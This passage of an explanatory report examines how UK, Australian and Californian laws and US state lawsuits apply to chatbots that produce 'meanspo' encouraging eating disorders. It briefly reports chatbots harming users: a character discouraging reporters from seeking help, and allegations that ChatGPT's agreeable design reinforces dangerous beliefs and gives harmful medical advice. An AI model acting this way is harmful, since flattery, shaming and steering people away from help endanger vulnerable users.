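Tessa's replies weren't cruel, and nobody had asked for cruelty, but the same thing could happen to a chatbot that handles requests for meanspo well. If clinicians checked its replies in March and the company switched to a new model in June, the check would no longer apply. Users would have no reason to trust the chatbot less, because its name and friendly manner would be the same.

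### Where the law applies

The main laws on chatbots and eating disorders protect children. Adults get much less, even though many people with eating disorders are adults.

| Rules | Do they name eating disorders? | Whom they protect |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes | Mainly children |
| Australia's industry codes | Yes, as disordered eating | Children |
| California's 2025 companion chatbot law | No, only suicide and self-harm | All users |
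| California's Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Yes, as disordered eating | Children |

#### The United Kingdom

Part 3 of the Online Safety Act, *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services* (2023), puts content that encourages or promotes an eating disorder in the most serious class of material harmful to children, alongside pornography and content that encourages suicide or self-injury. The wording also covers behaviours associated with an eating disorder, so the child doesn't need a diagnosis. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons briefing, explains that services children are likely to use must keep such material from them. For adults, the duties mostly concern illegal content, although the largest platforms must also offer adults tools for limiting legal material that promotes eating disorders. Beat, a British eating disorder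 charity, worked with civil servants and members of Parliament to strengthen the law.

Meanspo that tells a child to stop eating fits the definition well, but it is less clear whether the Act covers the chatbot that wrote it. Parliament wrote the Act for search engines and for services where users see each other's content. According to *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a guide from the UK regulator Ofcom, a chatbot falls outside the Act if it talks to only one user at a time, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

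A company's duties therefore depend on how its chatbot is set up, even if a teenager would receive the same insult from any of them. The law firm Winston Taylor works through several cases in *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026). If a user creates a character and shares it with others, the platform is a user-to-user service, and the law treats the character's output as content from a user. The rules would therefore cover a public coach of the kind Graphika found, but not a companion like Replika, which each person talks to alone. ChatGPT's search function may bring it under the rules for search engines, but the boundary is unclear. When a social network runs its own chatbot, the replies may not count as user-generated content.

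The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in spring 2026, gives ministers power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services and requires them to report on progress by 31 December 2026. But Winston Taylor explains that the power concerns illegal AI-generated content. Much pro-eating-disorder material is legal, even though the Online Safety Act treats it as harmful to children, so rules made under this power might still miss most meanspo.

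The government plans stronger regulation of chatbots, according to Ofcom's press release *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, which lists eating disorder content among the harmful things AI companions may produce. In the survey behind it, 35% of chatbot users aged 13 to 17 said they had role-played with one. Most of this role-play is surely harmless, but it means characters are a normal part of how teenagers use chatbots.

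#### Australia

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes in 2025 that apply directly to AI companions, whether or not users can see each other's content. This avoids the British uncertainty about one-to-one chatbots. Since March 2026, the codes have required services to protect children from material that promotes disordered eating, along with sexual content and material about suicide and self-harm. They do not change the protections for adults.

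#### California

California passed its first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), in October 2025. According to the technology site Built In, it requires companies to have a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. It covers users of any age but doesn't mention eating disorders. A court might count severe food restriction as self-harm, as some moderation systems do, but a company could argue otherwise. A rival bill that year, AB 1064, did mention disordered eating. It would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging disordered eating, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

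Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from encouraging a child to engage in disordered eating, as widely adopted clinical standards define it. The law did not change the protocol for adults.

Several other provisions apply to what investigators found on character platforms. A chatbot mustn't discourage a child from taking health concerns to a professional or a suitable adult. The boyfriend character discouraged Futurism's reporters from seeking such help. By default, a chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation into the next, although the rules are looser for users aged 16 and 17. This limit would make it harder for a coaching chatbot to keep a record of a child's lapses. Daily use stops at two hours unless a parent changes the setting.

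The law's list of forbidden conduct includes excessive praise, simulated romance and claims to be human, but not insults. Meanspo would be forbidden only if it counted as encouraging disordered eating, and a chatbot that only mocked a child's body might not meet that condition. The law also requires companies to assess and reduce the risk of severe emotional harm, but it defines this as harm to "a reasonable child", and the children meanspo harms are more vulnerable than most.

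The required risk assessments could matter more than the list. Companies must repeat them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the kind of check Tessa's upgrade needed. They must also cite the public benchmarks they consulted and, if they ran no other tests, justify that decision. Public tests of eating disorder advice hardly ever include a request for insults, so a company that relied on them alone could pass without learning how its chatbot responds to one.

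National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents on their behalf, can sue, including over a failure to prevent the forbidden conduct. Chatbots already on the market must have their first independent audits by 2029. A company can avoid determining its users' ages by giving everyone the children's protections, which is the only way the rule on disordered eating could reach adults.

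#### The state lawsuits

Older laws may protect adults sooner. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate cases, mainly under consumer protection law. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states claim ChatGPT's agreeable design leads it to reinforce dangerous beliefs and give harmful medical advice. They also say that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. No court has ruled on the allegations.

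OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, all the incidents in the suits may date from before August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has since said that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

Geo News and TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* report allegations about suicide, violence, delusions and medical advice, but none about eating disorders. The legal argument could still extend to meanspo, because consumer protection law covers differences between what a company tells the public and what it sells, and it doesn't require the victim to be a child. If a company's chatbot shames an ill adult for having dinner, a prosecutor could compare that with the company's published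 rule against promoting disordered eating.
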